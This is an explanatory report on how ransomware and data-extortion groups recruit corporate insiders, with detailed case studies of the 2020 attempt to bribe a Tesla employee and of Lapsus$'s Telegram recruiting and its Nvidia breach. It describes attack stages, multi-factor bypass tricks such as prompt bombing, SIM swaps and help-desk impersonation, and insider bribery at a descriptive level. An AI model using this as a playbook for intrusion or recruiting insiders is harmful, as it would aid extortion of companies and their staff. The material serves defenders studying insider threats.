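# Recruitment of corporate insiders by ransomware and extortion groups

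## What do extortion groups want from an employee?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many of the same criminals also practise data-theft extortion, in which they copy an organisation's data and demand payment not to publish or sell it, sometimes without encrypting anything. An extortion group is any criminal group that earns money in either way. Such a group first has to get into the victim's network. Most do this from outside, with stolen passwords, deceptive emails or software flaws, but some try to pay an insider instead. An insider here means anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, including contractors and suppliers' staff. A recruited insider knowingly helps an outside group, usually for money.

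How useful an insider is depends on how much of the attack they can do for the group, or spare it from doing.

### How an attack runs

Medusa is a ransomware brand that first appeared in 2021 and had hit more than 500 victims by April 2026. It is a convenient example because *#StopRansomware* (2025) describes its attacks from start to finish. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this advisory with the FBI and the health department and updated it in August 2026.

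An attack begins with initial access, the first foothold in the victim's network, such as a working login. Medusa's attackers get it mainly through phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and software that the victim has not patched. They can start using a newly announced flaw within 24 hours. They usually find a way in first and then see whose network it is. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes most of the trade this way, with criminals gathering access in bulk and then filtering it for victims worth extorting. Criminals who bribe an employee have to choose the company first, because an employee can only give them access to their own employer's network.

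The first computer seldom holds much of value, so the attackers then map the network, collect more passwords from the machines they reach, and move from one machine to the next. Medusa's attackers do much of this with ordinary remote-support programs, and may choose one that the victim already uses because it draws less attention.

Then they steal data by packing files into archives and uploading them to their own servers. Next, Medusa's program shuts down backup, security and database services, deletes the recovery copies that Windows keeps, and encrypts the files. The attackers also encrypt the victim's virtual machines (simulated computers on which many firms run their servers) and delete their own tools.

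The attackers leave a note telling the victim to contact them within 48 hours over an anonymous chat service. If nobody answers, they phone or email. They base the sum they demand on the victim's published revenue and offer a discount for paying quickly. They also use a leak site, a website where a group names its victims and publishes stolen data. Medusa's leak site shows a countdown to publication, which a victim can extend by a day for $10,000, and the group advertises the data for sale in the meantime. Some victims do not appear on the site while they are still negotiating, and the group uses the threat of listing them to bargain.

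Not every attack has every stage, and estimates of how common each stage is are hard to reconcile. *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) draws on cases handled by Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion. In the third quarter of 2025, Coveware saw data theft in 76% of its cases and spread through the network in 73%, and confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, classifies about half of the attacks it tracks as data theft and extortion in *New ransomware tactics to watch out for in 2026*. The samples differ, and a company whose systems have stopped working probably has more reason to call in a firm like Coveware. Theft alone can be enough for extortion, and an insider can sometimes steal data without any intrusion.

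### Who does which job

According to Coveware, about a decade ago the same criminals wrote the ransomware, broke into companies' networks and negotiated the ransom. As companies got better at restoring their files from backups, fewer paid. Attackers responded by stealing data as well, and around the same time they began to specialize in different parts of the work.

The usual arrangement now is ransomware-as-a-service, in which an operator supplies the malware and leak site, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. An affiliate logs in to the operator's web portal, generates a copy of the ransomware with its own encryption key, and often gets a chat system for negotiating. Affiliates' share has grown. The NCSC wrote in 2023 that operators had until recently taken about 45%, and that competition was pushing the figure down. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police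 agency's review of cybercrime, reports that Qilin, a leading operation in 2025, leaves affiliates 80% to 85%.

Europol describes some extortion groups as closed, with members who have probably known each other for years, write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. Conti, a Russian-speaking group that has since broken up, is understood to have paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission.

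Access brokers are criminals who obtain initial access and sell it to others. According to the NCSC, a broker buys stolen logins in bulk or scans the internet for vulnerable systems, discards any that don't belong to businesses, and tests the rest. The broker then estimates the size of the network, looks up the company's value in commercial databases, and sells the access for thousands of dollars. Medusa offers brokers between $100 and $1 million, and the chance to work for it exclusively.

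The negotiator may be yet another person. *Inside the world of ransomware*, by the security firm Northwave, reports from the firm's own conversations with ransomware groups that the people on the chat often did not know which company they were negotiating with or how the attackers had got in. Medusa's developers may handle the negotiation themselves when an affiliate is new or inexperienced.

A recruited insider plays roughly the same role in this arrangement as an access broker, and Europol lists insiders alongside brokers, phishing and unpatched software as common routes to initial access. Because the affiliate typically obtains and uses the access, the person making an employee an offer may well be an affiliate, or someone working for one, whatever group's name is on the message. This matters to anyone promised a share of the ransom. The FBI found that after one victim paid Medusa, a second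 Medusa member contacted the victim, said the negotiator had stolen the money, and asked for half of it again.

### What an insider can supply

The simplest thing an employee can give an extortion group is a password or a remote login. The group then doesn't need phishing, password guessing or infostealers, which are malicious programs that collect the passwords saved on a computer. But groups can also buy stolen logins, usually for under $100 each according to the NCSC, so bribing an employee for one looks like poor value.

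A stolen password often can't get past multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as approving a prompt on a phone. Criminals have several ways around this, but they all take effort. CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory on a group known for social engineering (tricking people into giving access rather than paying them for it), lists the main ones. The attackers send repeated prompts until the employee presses "Accept", pose as IT staff and ask for the one-time code, or persuade a phone company to move the employee's number to a SIM card they control (a SIM swap). They don't need any of these methods if a willing employee approves the prompt for them.

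Microsoft (2022) found that Lapsus$, a group that practised extortion without ransomware, paid employees either to share their password and approve the multifactor authentication prompt, or to install remote-control software on a work computer.

An employee who runs a file for the group on a work computer removes the need for a malicious attachment, or for a phone call in which a fake help desk talks someone into installing a remote-access tool. The group gets a machine that is already logged in and that the company's systems trust. As an outsider, Lapsus$ sometimes had to register its own computer in the victim's directory to satisfy rules about which devices could connect. Physical presence can also matter. Recorded Future relays an FBI account of attackers who had fooled an employee over the phone but could not install their tools remotely because security controls stopped them. They hired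 a gig worker, who thought it was a normal IT job, to go into the office and steal the data.

An ordinary employee's account gets an extortion group through only the first stage of an intrusion. After getting a standard login, Lapsus$ still had to search code repositories and chat channels for better passwords, and exploit flaws in internal servers, before it had an administrator's powers. Security firms tend to describe insider access as a way to skip the break-in. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, a study of underground advertisements over two years, describes buying access from an insider as completing the whole intrusion in one purchase. This seems right for a systems administrator but too strong for most other employees.

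Copying data is different because the employee may already have all the access it requires. Once inside a network, Scattered Spider's members search document stores, code repositories and backups for data worth stealing. An employee who works with the files knows where they are and can copy them without anyone having to break in, spread through the network or set up an upload. If the group needs only to steal data, the insider has then done most of the attack. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*, from June 2026, lists data theft among the things recruiters pay for, along with access to systems and planting malware.

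Even a few screenshots can be useful, because they show an outsider how the company's systems and procedures work. Lapsus$ worked hard to learn about its targets' teams, help desks and suppliers, and even joined victims' crisis calls to hear how they were responding.

At an AI company, the files might include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. TrendAI predicts that criminals will seek more employees who can extract weights.

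Lastly, some employees have authority over a process, such as resetting accounts, approving payments or moving phone numbers to new SIM cards. TrendAI rates these insiders as the most valuable, above those who only have access to a system. A bribed help-desk worker, for example, can reset a password without the repeated calls that Scattered Spider's members make from outside, first to learn what steps the help desk follows, then to collect the personal details it will ask for, and finally to impersonate the employee. The insider need not work for the victim, since many companies contract out their help desks and a SIM swap requires an employee of the phone company.

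The study behind TrendAI's ranking covers criminal buyers in general, not only extortion groups. Many of these buyers want fraudulent refunds, false delivery scans or the return of a banned social media account. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026), which draws on research by the intelligence firm Intel 471, describes a similarly general market where information lookups, account resets and transaction approvals are sold as services. An extortion group has an obvious use for an account reset but much less use for a false delivery scan.

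A group mostly needs help with the early stages of an attack, and might pay an employee for it. The operator already provides the encrypting program, the leak site and often the negotiation, which leaves an insider little to do in the later stages.

### Recruited insiders and other insiders

Official definitions of an insider are broad. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* includes anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, so former staff count, and it covers unintentional as well as deliberate harm. Recruited insiders are a much narrower group. They come close to the "collusive threats" category in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, in which one or more insiders work with an outside party, often because cybercriminals have recruited them. Four other kinds of people appear in the same statistics and news stories.

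An employee who falls for social engineering may do exactly what a recruited insider does, such as approving a login prompt, but the recruited insider knows they are helping an attacker. Intel 471's *Recruit, dupe and coerce* accordingly separates manipulated insiders from malicious ones, and both from negligent ones. Manipulated and malicious insiders can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because a login record shows that someone approved a prompt but not why, and an employee who took money has good reason to claim they were fooled.

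Some employees steal data and extort their employer on their own initiative, with no outside group to recruit them or share the proceeds. Some of them have a grievance; CISA mentions people who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal. Pogorelec reports that self-proclaimed insiders also offer access for sale on criminal forums. Although these employees make the first move, they count as recruited insiders once they knowingly help a group.

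Other people take a job in order to steal. Intel 471 found criminals looking for applicants willing to get hired at a chosen company and then misuse their access. This overlaps heavily with recruiting existing employees, because the person works with an outside group, but the plan comes before the employment. A company therefore has a chance to catch it when checking applicants, whereas an employee who accepts a bribe after five years may have been honest when hired.

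A state agent works for a government and may not be seeking a ransom. North Korea's remote IT workers are both state agents and false applicants, since they get hired under false pretences. Recorded Future judges that they almost certainly steal proprietary information, install backdoors or assist larger operations. State activity also overlaps with ordinary crime. Europol reports that states use criminal groups as proxies for data theft and ransomware attacks, and that some of those criminals don't know whom they are serving. An employee recruited by such a group would be even less likely to know.

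## What happened when a gang tried to bribe a Tesla employee in 2020?

In the summer of 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, flew to the United States and offered a Tesla employee $500,000 to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. For two weeks the employee kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents listened. The case left a rare, detailed record of an extortion group bargaining with the person it wanted to bribe.

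Most of that record is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), a criminal complaint with a sworn statement by an FBI agent in Reno. The agent wrote the statement to justify an arrest and did not include everything he knew. The account of events up to 3 August rests on the employee's memory, supported by phone messages and travel records. The FBI monitored the meetings from 7 August, but the two men spoke Russian and the complaint relies on summary translations. Tesla appears in the complaint only as "Victim Company A". *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions* (Pressman, 2020) reported that Elon Musk had confirmed on Twitter that his company was the target.

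*Human Intelligence Recruitment of an Employee to Deliver Ransomware with Charles Finfrock*, a podcast episode from the security firm Nisos, gives a second account through an interview with a member of the Tesla insider-threat team that received the employee's report.

### The approach

Kriuchkov and the employee had known each other in 2016 but, according to Finfrock, had not been in touch since. On 16 July 2020 Kriuchkov sent the employee a WhatsApp message, using a number he had got from a mutual acquaintance. He said he was travelling to the United States and was willing to drive from California to Nevada to visit. The employee invited him.

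The employee was a Russian immigrant with no criminal record and no technical role. Finfrock doesn't know why the group picked him, but guesses that the old friendship and his physical access to the network mattered more than his job.

Kriuchkov landed in New York on 28 July on a tourist visa, bought a phone there the next day, and flew on to San Francisco. On 31 July he drove a rented car to a hotel in Sparks, outside Reno, where Tesla has its battery plant. Over the weekend he went on trips with the employee and two of the employee's associates, the second to Lake Tahoe. He paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling at the hotel, and tried to stay out of photographs. At the lake he said he would just remember the sunset, but then reluctantly posed with the others.

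On Monday 3 August the two men had dinner, then drank at a bar until last call. Kriuchkov put his phone on top of the employee's, moved both to arm's length, and told the employee he had really come to America to see him. He said he worked for a "group" that did "special projects", by which he meant paying employees to introduce malware into their companies' networks. The group would pay the employee $500,000, in cash or Bitcoin. When the employee hesitated, Kriuchkov offered to add some of his own fee. He told the employee to think about it for a few days and not to tell anyone.

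The employee told his manager, who told the site's security officer, who phoned Finfrock. Within a few hours, Finfrock had checked that the man had no history of making strange reports, spoken to everyone who had relayed this one, and interviewed the employee. Pressman writes that the employee contacted the FBI himself, but according to the complaint, he went to the company's security office first. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* gives the same account as the complaint and adds that the company promptly called the FBI. By the next meeting, four days after the offer, agents were watching and recording.

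### The planned attack

The employee would have had little to do on the day of the attack. The group would send him the malware on a thumb drive or as an email attachment, whichever he preferred. Finfrock says opening the attachment would have looked like an accident. The computer then had to keep running for six to eight hours, about one work shift.

The group also planned a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a company's systems with junk traffic. The attack would distract Tesla's security staff, who would think they had beaten it, while the malware copied data out of the network. The group would then threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid. According to the employee, Kriuchkov said the group expected to get $4 million.

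The complaint describes only extortion through data theft and a threat to publish the data, though press reports often call this a ransomware plot. Finfrock remembers the employee saying that the group would also encrypt Tesla's files. Both accounts could be right, since the complaint leaves things out.

The group seems to have expected its malware to get further than a non-technical employee's own access would. Kriuchkov said the group had to pay $250,000 for a program designed for Tesla's network, and that preparing it would take ten to twelve days once they had a deal. Before plugging anything in, the employee would have to help by describing the network's authorizations and procedures. According to Finfrock, the group also wanted to know whether Tesla blocked thumb drives and, if so, whether the employee could get round the block.

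Kriuchkov admitted that he didn't understand the technical side very well. He said others in the group would make sure nobody could trace the malware to the employee, and could even make a colleague look responsible if there was someone the employee wanted to teach a lesson.

### Half a million or a million dollars?

Reports put the bribe at either $500,000 or $1 million because the offer went up. Kriuchkov offered $500,000 on 3 August. On 7 August, in a parked car at a Reno gas station, the employee said he would need $1 million. Kriuchkov was sympathetic but had to ask the group, and on 18 August he said the group had agreed.

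The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020) gave the higher figure in its subheading, and many news reports also gave it. The judge used the lower figure at sentencing.

Kriuchkov and the group shared the cost of the increase. On 7 August he had told the employee that the group was paying him $500,000 too, and that he would give up most of it to get a deal. At one point he said $50,000 to $100,000 would be enough for him. When the group agreed to pay the employee $1 million, it cut Kriuchkov's fee to $250,000, so its total bill for the two men rose from $1 million to $1.25 million. If the other figures he gave were true, the boss would get $2 million of the expected $4 million and the malware would cost $250,000, leaving $500,000 for everyone else.

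Nobody paid the $500,000 or the $1 million, and the $500,000 is the better guide to what the group was prepared to offer unprompted. The employee was already working with the FBI when he asked for $1 million, and Finfrock says the FBI directed his side of the negotiation. The group had called the sum the most it had ever offered an insider, but it could promise a large payment after the job without spending anything.

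### Who pays first?

The two sides spent much of the next two weeks discussing how each could trust the other to keep the deal. The employee said he wanted $50,000 in advance, in case he installed the malware and Kriuchkov then didn't pay. Kriuchkov thought this was reasonable, though he had only $10,000 with him, and asked what would stop the employee from taking the money and doing nothing. The employee replied that the group would surely find a way to pressure him.

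On 17 August, at a restaurant in Reno, Kriuchkov said the group had never paid an insider in advance. He then called a member of the group, apparently overseas, on WhatsApp, using a second phone as a hotspot. The man suggested escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. The group would deposit the money on a website beforehand and tell the employee afterwards how to withdraw it. Kriuchkov said the group had used "Exploit" for this before, probably meaning the Russian-language crime forum of that name, which has an escrow service.

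Escrow works reasonably well between criminals who use the same forum and have reputations there to lose. The Tesla employee would instead have had to trust a website that the gang had chosen. He said he couldn't trust anyone, and asked whether the group could send $50,000 in Bitcoin to Kriuchkov, who could turn it into cash. The man on the phone agreed to send the money, but said the employee would get it only when the job was finished.

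The next day the group refused to pay any advance. Kriuchkov instead offered to record a video with the employee in which he would promise the $1 million, as a kind of contract. The video would have given the employee some leverage over Kriuchkov but none over the people with the money, and it would also have incriminated the employee.

On 19 August Kriuchkov said the group had agreed to pay $8,500 to $11,000 in advance, depending on the Bitcoin exchange rate. He installed the Tor Browser, which hides a user's identity online, on the employee's phone and began to set up a Bitcoin wallet. The employee stopped him and said he would do it himself. The FBI had told the employee to do this so that it could control the wallet.

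No Bitcoin arrived. When Kriuchkov met the employee on 21 August, he said the group had delayed the Tesla project because it was finishing another one, from which it expected a large payout. He gave the employee a phone and told him to keep it in airplane mode until someone called "Kisa" sent him a smiley face on WhatsApp. The employee was to do nothing until the money came.

### Arrest and sentence

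An FBI agent phoned Kriuchkov that same day and told him he was under investigation, according to *Russian who tried to hack Tesla last summer pleads guilty* (Cimpanu, 2021). Kriuchkov drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket. The FBI arrested him there on 22 August.

He first pleaded not guilty, but on 18 March 2021 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to intentionally cause damage to a protected computer, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The plea agreement, which Cimpanu obtained, set out four to ten months in prison, no fine, and $14,824.88 in restitution to Tesla.

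Judge Miranda Du accepted the deal on 24 May 2021, as the Associated Press' *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* (2021) reported. She sentenced him to ten months, roughly the time he had already spent in custody. He was to stay in custody until he left the country, and would face three years of federal supervision if he remained in the United States or came back. "I'm sorry for my decision," he told the court.

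Finfrock thinks the sentence was light because the company caught the plot so early. The company had lost little besides its investigators' time, so prosecutors had hardly any damage to show, which he calls a bit of a loophole.

Prosecutors never alleged that the Russian government was involved, but Kriuchkov told a judge that the government knew of his case. He had also told the employee that one of the group's hackers held a senior job at a Russian government bank. Finfrock guesses that Russian authorities chose not to intervene.

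### The group's other "projects"

Kriuchkov told the employee that the group had done this successfully several times, each time with an employee of the target company installing the malware. He named some of the companies, but the complaint does not repeat the names. He said the oldest operation had taken place three and a half years earlier and that the insider still worked for the company. Kriuchkov said he had taken part in two of the operations himself and was paid in cash. He also said that victims usually negotiated, that one had paid $4 million of the $6 million demanded, and that only one had ever paid in full.

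All of these claims come from the recruiter, whose own fee depended on the employee agreeing. His story about an insider who kept his job addressed the employee's worry about getting caught, and his account of past ransoms made it seem that the gang could afford the promised $1 million. The FBI's statement reports these stories without confirming any of them, and the guilty plea covers only the Tesla conspiracy.

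Two details sound less like salesmanship, though neither is conclusive. Before phoning his associate, Kriuchkov asked the employee not to mention that he had talked about other victims, but he could have been acting. He also said that one project had failed because of its insider, but he said so while warning that the group could drop Tesla and work on something else. Finfrock, who heard the story soon afterwards, could not tell whether this was the group's first attempt or its twentieth.

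### What one failed attempt can tell us

The case is good evidence of how this group worked. It chose an employee it could reach through a friend, and paid for a weekend of outings before mentioning any crime. It split the work between a recruiter, people who handled money, and people who understood the malware, much as other extortion groups do. It also worked slowly. More than five weeks after the first message, it had no malware on Tesla's network, and its recruiter was in the United States, travelling under his own passport.

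*Russian man pleads guilty in Nevada to plot to extort Tesla* (Ritter, Bajak and Sonner) reports that cybersecurity experts found the case exceptional because of the risks Kriuchkov took. Most extortionists work from countries that won't extradite them. Ransomware groups have since made most of their offers to insiders through messages and advertisements, which don't put anyone within reach of the FBI.

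The case is little help in estimating how often such bribes work, because it became public through the employee's report. Had he accepted, Tesla might have concluded that a worker had opened a malicious attachment by mistake, and the group had every reason to keep quiet. Had he refused and told nobody, the offer would have left no trace either. We would therefore expect the best-documented approach to be one that somebody reported, whether 1% or 50% of employees accept.

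People in the industry have drawn opposite conclusions from the Tesla case. Katie Nickels of the security firm Red Canary told Uchill, in *Tesla employee rejected a $1 million bribe to install malware*, that it is "very easy to overweight its importance", since criminals could get in without sending anyone to meet an employee. Finfrock would be surprised if insiders were not helping in the vast majority of cases, though he admits that this reflects his own experience. The Tesla case does not support a figure that high. He also recommends that companies investigate people who click on malware links before reminding them to be careful, in case the click was deliberate.

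## How did Lapsus$ advertise for insiders, and did one let it into Nvidia?

Lapsus$ advertised for insiders on the messaging app Telegram, in a channel that had more than 45,000 subscribers by March 2022, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). Kriuchkov, by contrast, had told the Tesla employee to keep his offer secret.

Lapsus$ extorted companies without using ransomware in 2021 and 2022. After copying a company's data, its members often deleted the company's systems. The fullest account of the group is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board, a panel of officials and industry experts, put the known membership at eight to ten people as of April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil. Several were minors, and the apparent leader was a 17-year-old in Britain.

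Even the board had trouble getting the facts, because only six of the 12 victims it contacted took part. Members of Lapsus$ also worked with other groups, so the board did not try to determine who carried out each attack. Many of its findings cover similar criminals as well as Lapsus$.

DarkOwl's *Darknet Threat Actor Report* traces the name Lapsus$ to forum posts from July 2021 about data stolen from the game maker Electronic Arts (EA). The group leaked the data in August after failing to get $28 million for it. In December it attacked Brazil's health ministry, and for the next two months nearly all its victims were in Latin America or Portugal, which led some observers to think the members were Brazilian. But DarkOwl noticed that a screenshot from inside the Brazilian phone company Claro also showed the weather on the attacker's own desktop. It was 4°C on the evening of Christmas Day, which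 fitted London but not São Paulo.

In late February 2022, Lapsus$ moved on to large technology companies, starting with Nvidia. The name has since reappeared in Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, a group KrebsOnSecurity covered in 2025, and in connection with a claimed 2026 breach of the AI-training contractor Mercor.

### The advertisement of 10 March 2022

Lapsus$ posted its best-known advertisement on Telegram on 10 March 2022, under the heading "We recruit employees/insider at the following!!!!" Flashpoint's *All About LAPSUS$* lists the four kinds of employer in the advertisement: telecoms companies, large software and gaming companies, call centres and similar outsourcing firms, and companies that host servers. The group also named particular companies, including Microsoft, Apple, EA, IBM and the phone companies Claro, Telefonica and AT&T (Paganini, 2022, *Lapsus$ Ransomware Group is hiring,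 it announced recruitment of insiders*).

Lapsus$ told readers that it wanted a way into the network, not data. They could offer, for example, a login for the VPN or remote desktop that staff use to work from home, or a session on the remote-control program AnyDesk.

This request made sense because an employee can copy only the files they can open and recognise as valuable, whereas a group with remote access can search for itself. As described earlier, Lapsus$ was good at turning an ordinary login into an administrator's. Sharing a login may also have seemed less serious to the employee than stealing files, and they could later claim that somebody had stolen their password.

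Many of the employers on the list were useful mainly for the access they gave to other targets. A phone company's employee can carry out SIM swaps, and a call-centre worker may have access to the systems of several client companies. Lapsus$ had already exploited one such relationship in January 2022, when it compromised the computer of a support contractor at an outsourcing firm and used it to reach the internal tools of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. When the group published screenshots in March, it said on Telegram that it had been interested only in Okta's customers.

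The advertisement promised payment without naming a sum or currency, according to ReliaQuest's *Meet Lapsus$*. The group was more specific on other occasions.

### Was the recruiting new?

Lapsus$ had been soliciting insiders on Telegram since December 2021, as the security firm Flashpoint observed, and may have started slightly earlier. Rapid7, another security firm, mistakenly described the March advertisement as a departure from earlier attacks, in which it said the group had relied on phishing.

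On 12 December 2021, two days after the attack on the health ministry, the group offered $15,000 to any member of its Telegram chat who worked for Brazil's Federal Police and could provide access to the internal network. Later that month it claimed to have broken into Claro. Silent Push's *Lapsus$ Group* (2022) points to an earlier post in which the group was looking to buy a Claro employee's login. Sources told KrebsOnSecurity that the group had been recruiting on several social media platforms since at least November 2021. The apparent leader had offered employees of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs" in a Reddit post that year.

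Rapid7 was also wrong to treat phishing as the group's only earlier method. The people who broke into EA in 2021 said they had bought access, as described below.

Recruiting openly was more unusual. Christian Lees of the security firm Resecurity told Paganini that criminals had previously made such offers covertly, through LinkedIn or personal email. Lapsus$ had already been posting openly for months before its March advertisement. That advertisement probably got much more attention because the group had just leaked data from Nvidia and Samsung, and journalists were reading the channel.

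### Did anyone accept?

Microsoft found that in some cases Lapsus$ got into an organisation through employees it had recruited, some of whom worked for the organisation's suppliers or business partners. Microsoft did not name the organisations or say how many there were.

Flashpoint, writing in the same month, had not seen any case where an insider's access led to an attack. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding, because Flashpoint was watching the group's channels and, as it pointed out, anyone who wanted to sell access would have switched to private messages. Microsoft's finding deserves more weight because the company was helping customers deal with break-ins and could better see how the attackers got in.

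Flashpoint nevertheless judged, with moderate confidence, that buying access from insiders was at least one of the group's ways in, and possibly the main one. It based this on the group's history of asking for such access. That history seems to be weak evidence that insiders were the main way in, since the group would also have kept posting advertisements if they weren't working.

Two victims, Claro and Microsoft, do fit the pattern of a request followed by an attack. Motherboard noted that Lapsus$ had sought Microsoft employees earlier in March, before the group claimed on 20 March to have broken into the company. Microsoft confirmed that the attackers had compromised one account with limited access, and said they had used the kinds of tactics described in its analysis. Those tactics include paying employees, but also half a dozen others. Lapsus$ named and attacked many large companies,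 so some overlap would have occurred anyway.

The group's publicity also had a cost. It announced the Microsoft theft on Telegram before the download had finished, and Microsoft cut it off.

### The other ways in

Lapsus$ used several methods to get working logins, including bribery, and the other methods help show how much it needed insiders.

The $20,000 a week was for SIM swaps, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. A swap let the attackers capture login codes and reset the passwords of any account that used the number. A weekly rate makes sense because a phone company's employee can do swaps repeatedly, while the group has to buy a VPN login only once. The board found that attackers had recruited insiders in phone shops, where pay is low, employers do little vetting and some of the staff are minors.

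But Lapsus$ could also make the swaps without a willing employee. It took over the accounts of phone-company staff and contractors and used the company's own customer-management tools. It once tried this on phones belonging to FBI and Defense Department personnel, but failed because their accounts had extra protection.

The group also bought passwords and session tokens, the small files that keep a browser logged in, from criminal forums, and collected more with an infostealer called Redline. The best-documented example is the attack on EA. The hackers told Motherboard that they bought authentication cookies for EA's internal chat on a criminal market called Genesis, used them to pose as an employee who was already logged in, and then persuaded an IT support worker to give them access to EA's network. KrebsOnSecurity reports a researcher's evidence that at least one member of Lapsus$ was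 involved. The leader's Telegram account had used the same alias as the person who first announced the hack.

Lapsus$ also sent repeated login prompts and called help desks, much as Scattered Spider did. It sometimes sent the prompts late at night. Microsoft found that the group's caller sounded like a native English speaker and could answer recovery questions such as a mother's maiden name.

The board estimated that unskilled attackers could buy what they needed for a few thousand dollars and use it against well-defended companies. A recruited insider was a more dependable way to get the login prompt approved, but the group often got approval without paying for it.

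The leader seems to have sought insiders much as he sought other things he wanted to buy. In October 2020, he advertised on a criminal forum a budget of $100,000 for flaws that software makers didn't yet know about, plus $10,000 for anyone who introduced him to a seller. The board's researchers saw no such flaws used in any of the attacks they studied, so he may never have spent the money. He may not have paid insiders the sums he offered them either, and nobody has published a record of what he paid.

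### The Nvidia breach

Nvidia, which designs graphics processors used for gaming, cryptocurrency mining and AI, discovered an intruder in its network on 23 February 2022. It tightened its security, hired outside specialists and told the police. On 1 March it confirmed that the attacker had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information and was leaking them online. It had found no ransomware and expected no disruption to its business, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022).

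Lapsus$ claimed much more, saying it had been on Nvidia's servers for about a week, had gained administrator rights and had copied at least a terabyte of data, as PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* reported. The data supposedly included chip designs and the source code of the software that runs the chips. Nvidia didn't say how much was stolen in those first statements, so the terabyte figure is the group's own.

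The group also complained that Nvidia had hacked it back. It said Nvidia had connected to the virtual machine that held the stolen files and encrypted them, but that the group had kept copies. Nvidia did not confirm this. The claim is at least possible, since Microsoft found that Lapsus$ tended to download stolen data to a computer it had joined to the victim's network, where the victim might be able to reach it.

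#### The demands

Lapsus$ first demanded that Nvidia remove a limit called Lite Hash Rate from every 30-series graphics card, and threatened to leak what it called the "hw folder", for hardware, if Nvidia refused. Nvidia had added the limit the year before to slow the cards down when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to stop miners from buying up cards that gamers wanted during a shortage. In its message, reproduced by the security firm Sophos, the group said it had "decided to help mining and gaming community".

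Lapsus$ also tried to make money from the miners by advertising a program that would get round the limit. Flashpoint reports that the group would not consider offers below $1 million. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which does not name Nvidia, adds that the group wanted a percentage of the buyer's proceeds. The board says the group made this offer after the extortion had failed, but TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* describes the group as selling the bypass while it was still making the threat. It is unknown whether anyone bought it.

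On 1 March the group changed its terms and demanded that Nvidia make the drivers for all its current and future cards open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). Drivers are the programs a computer uses to control its graphics card, and open-sourcing them would let anyone read and reuse the code. According to Digital Trends, the group set a deadline of Friday 4 March and said the hardware folder was 250 gigabytes.

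#### The leak

Nvidia evidently did not satisfy the group, which kept publishing the company's files. An early release of about 20 gigabytes contained material on the driver and the mining limit. By 10 March the group had also released the credentials of more than 71,000 Nvidia employees and the source code of DLSS, which uses AI to improve the images in games. The leaked files also had information about what seemed to be six unannounced graphics processors. Flashpoint put the total released by late March at 150 gigabytes, well short of the terabyte the group had claimed.

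Silent Push inferred that the two sides had either not negotiated or not reached a deal. The FBI told the board that it had found no evidence that anyone had paid Lapsus$ a ransom, though it couldn't rule out undisclosed payments. One security company told the board that some victims had paid.

### Did an insider let them in?

The advertisement of 10 March could not have led to the breach, because Nvidia had found the intruders 15 days earlier. If the group had been inside for a week by then, it got in about three weeks before the advertisement appeared. The order is easy to confuse because news stories about the two events ran so close together.

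The group could still have recruited an Nvidia insider through an earlier offer, since it had been looking for insiders for at least two months before the breach. But when Nvidia confirmed the theft, it did not explain how the attackers got in. Microsoft does not name the companies where it found recruited employees. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, helped several organisations respond to Lapsus$ attacks and had seen the group soliciting employees. It lists old data leaks, purchases and targeted phishing as sources of the group's logins, but doesn't link any of them to Nvidia.

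Silent Push came closest to suggesting an insider. Its researchers first thought the appeals for employees might explain how the group kept getting into such large companies. After seeing the Okta screenshots, they wondered whether the group had got in through Okta. They had no evidence that the Okta access had led to Nvidia, so that theory explains the Nvidia breach no better.

The stolen employee credentials also don't show whether an insider let the group in. The group took them during the breach, and would have done so whether it got in by bribery or by deception.

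The only evidence for an insider at Nvidia is the group's habits, which also included several easier methods. At EA, where the hackers described how they got in, they combined a purchase with deception. Lanterman (2023) quotes a BBC report on the later court case that attributes "con-man like tricks" to the gang. A bribed employee is possible, but it seems more likely that the group bought a login or obtained one by deception. Nvidia should not count as a documented case of insider recruitment.

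### Arrests and a court finding

City of London Police arrested seven people aged between 16 and 21 on 24 March 2022 and released them all under investigation. Five days later Lapsus$ announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted data from another victim. On 1 April the police said they had charged two teenagers.

In September they arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire on suspicion of hacking, shortly after attacks on Uber and Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto. Brazilian police arrested a suspected member in October. The FBI last saw the group active that September and thought the arrests had probably stopped it.

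In 2023 a court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had been a member of Lapsus$. Lanterman writes that he had leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail.

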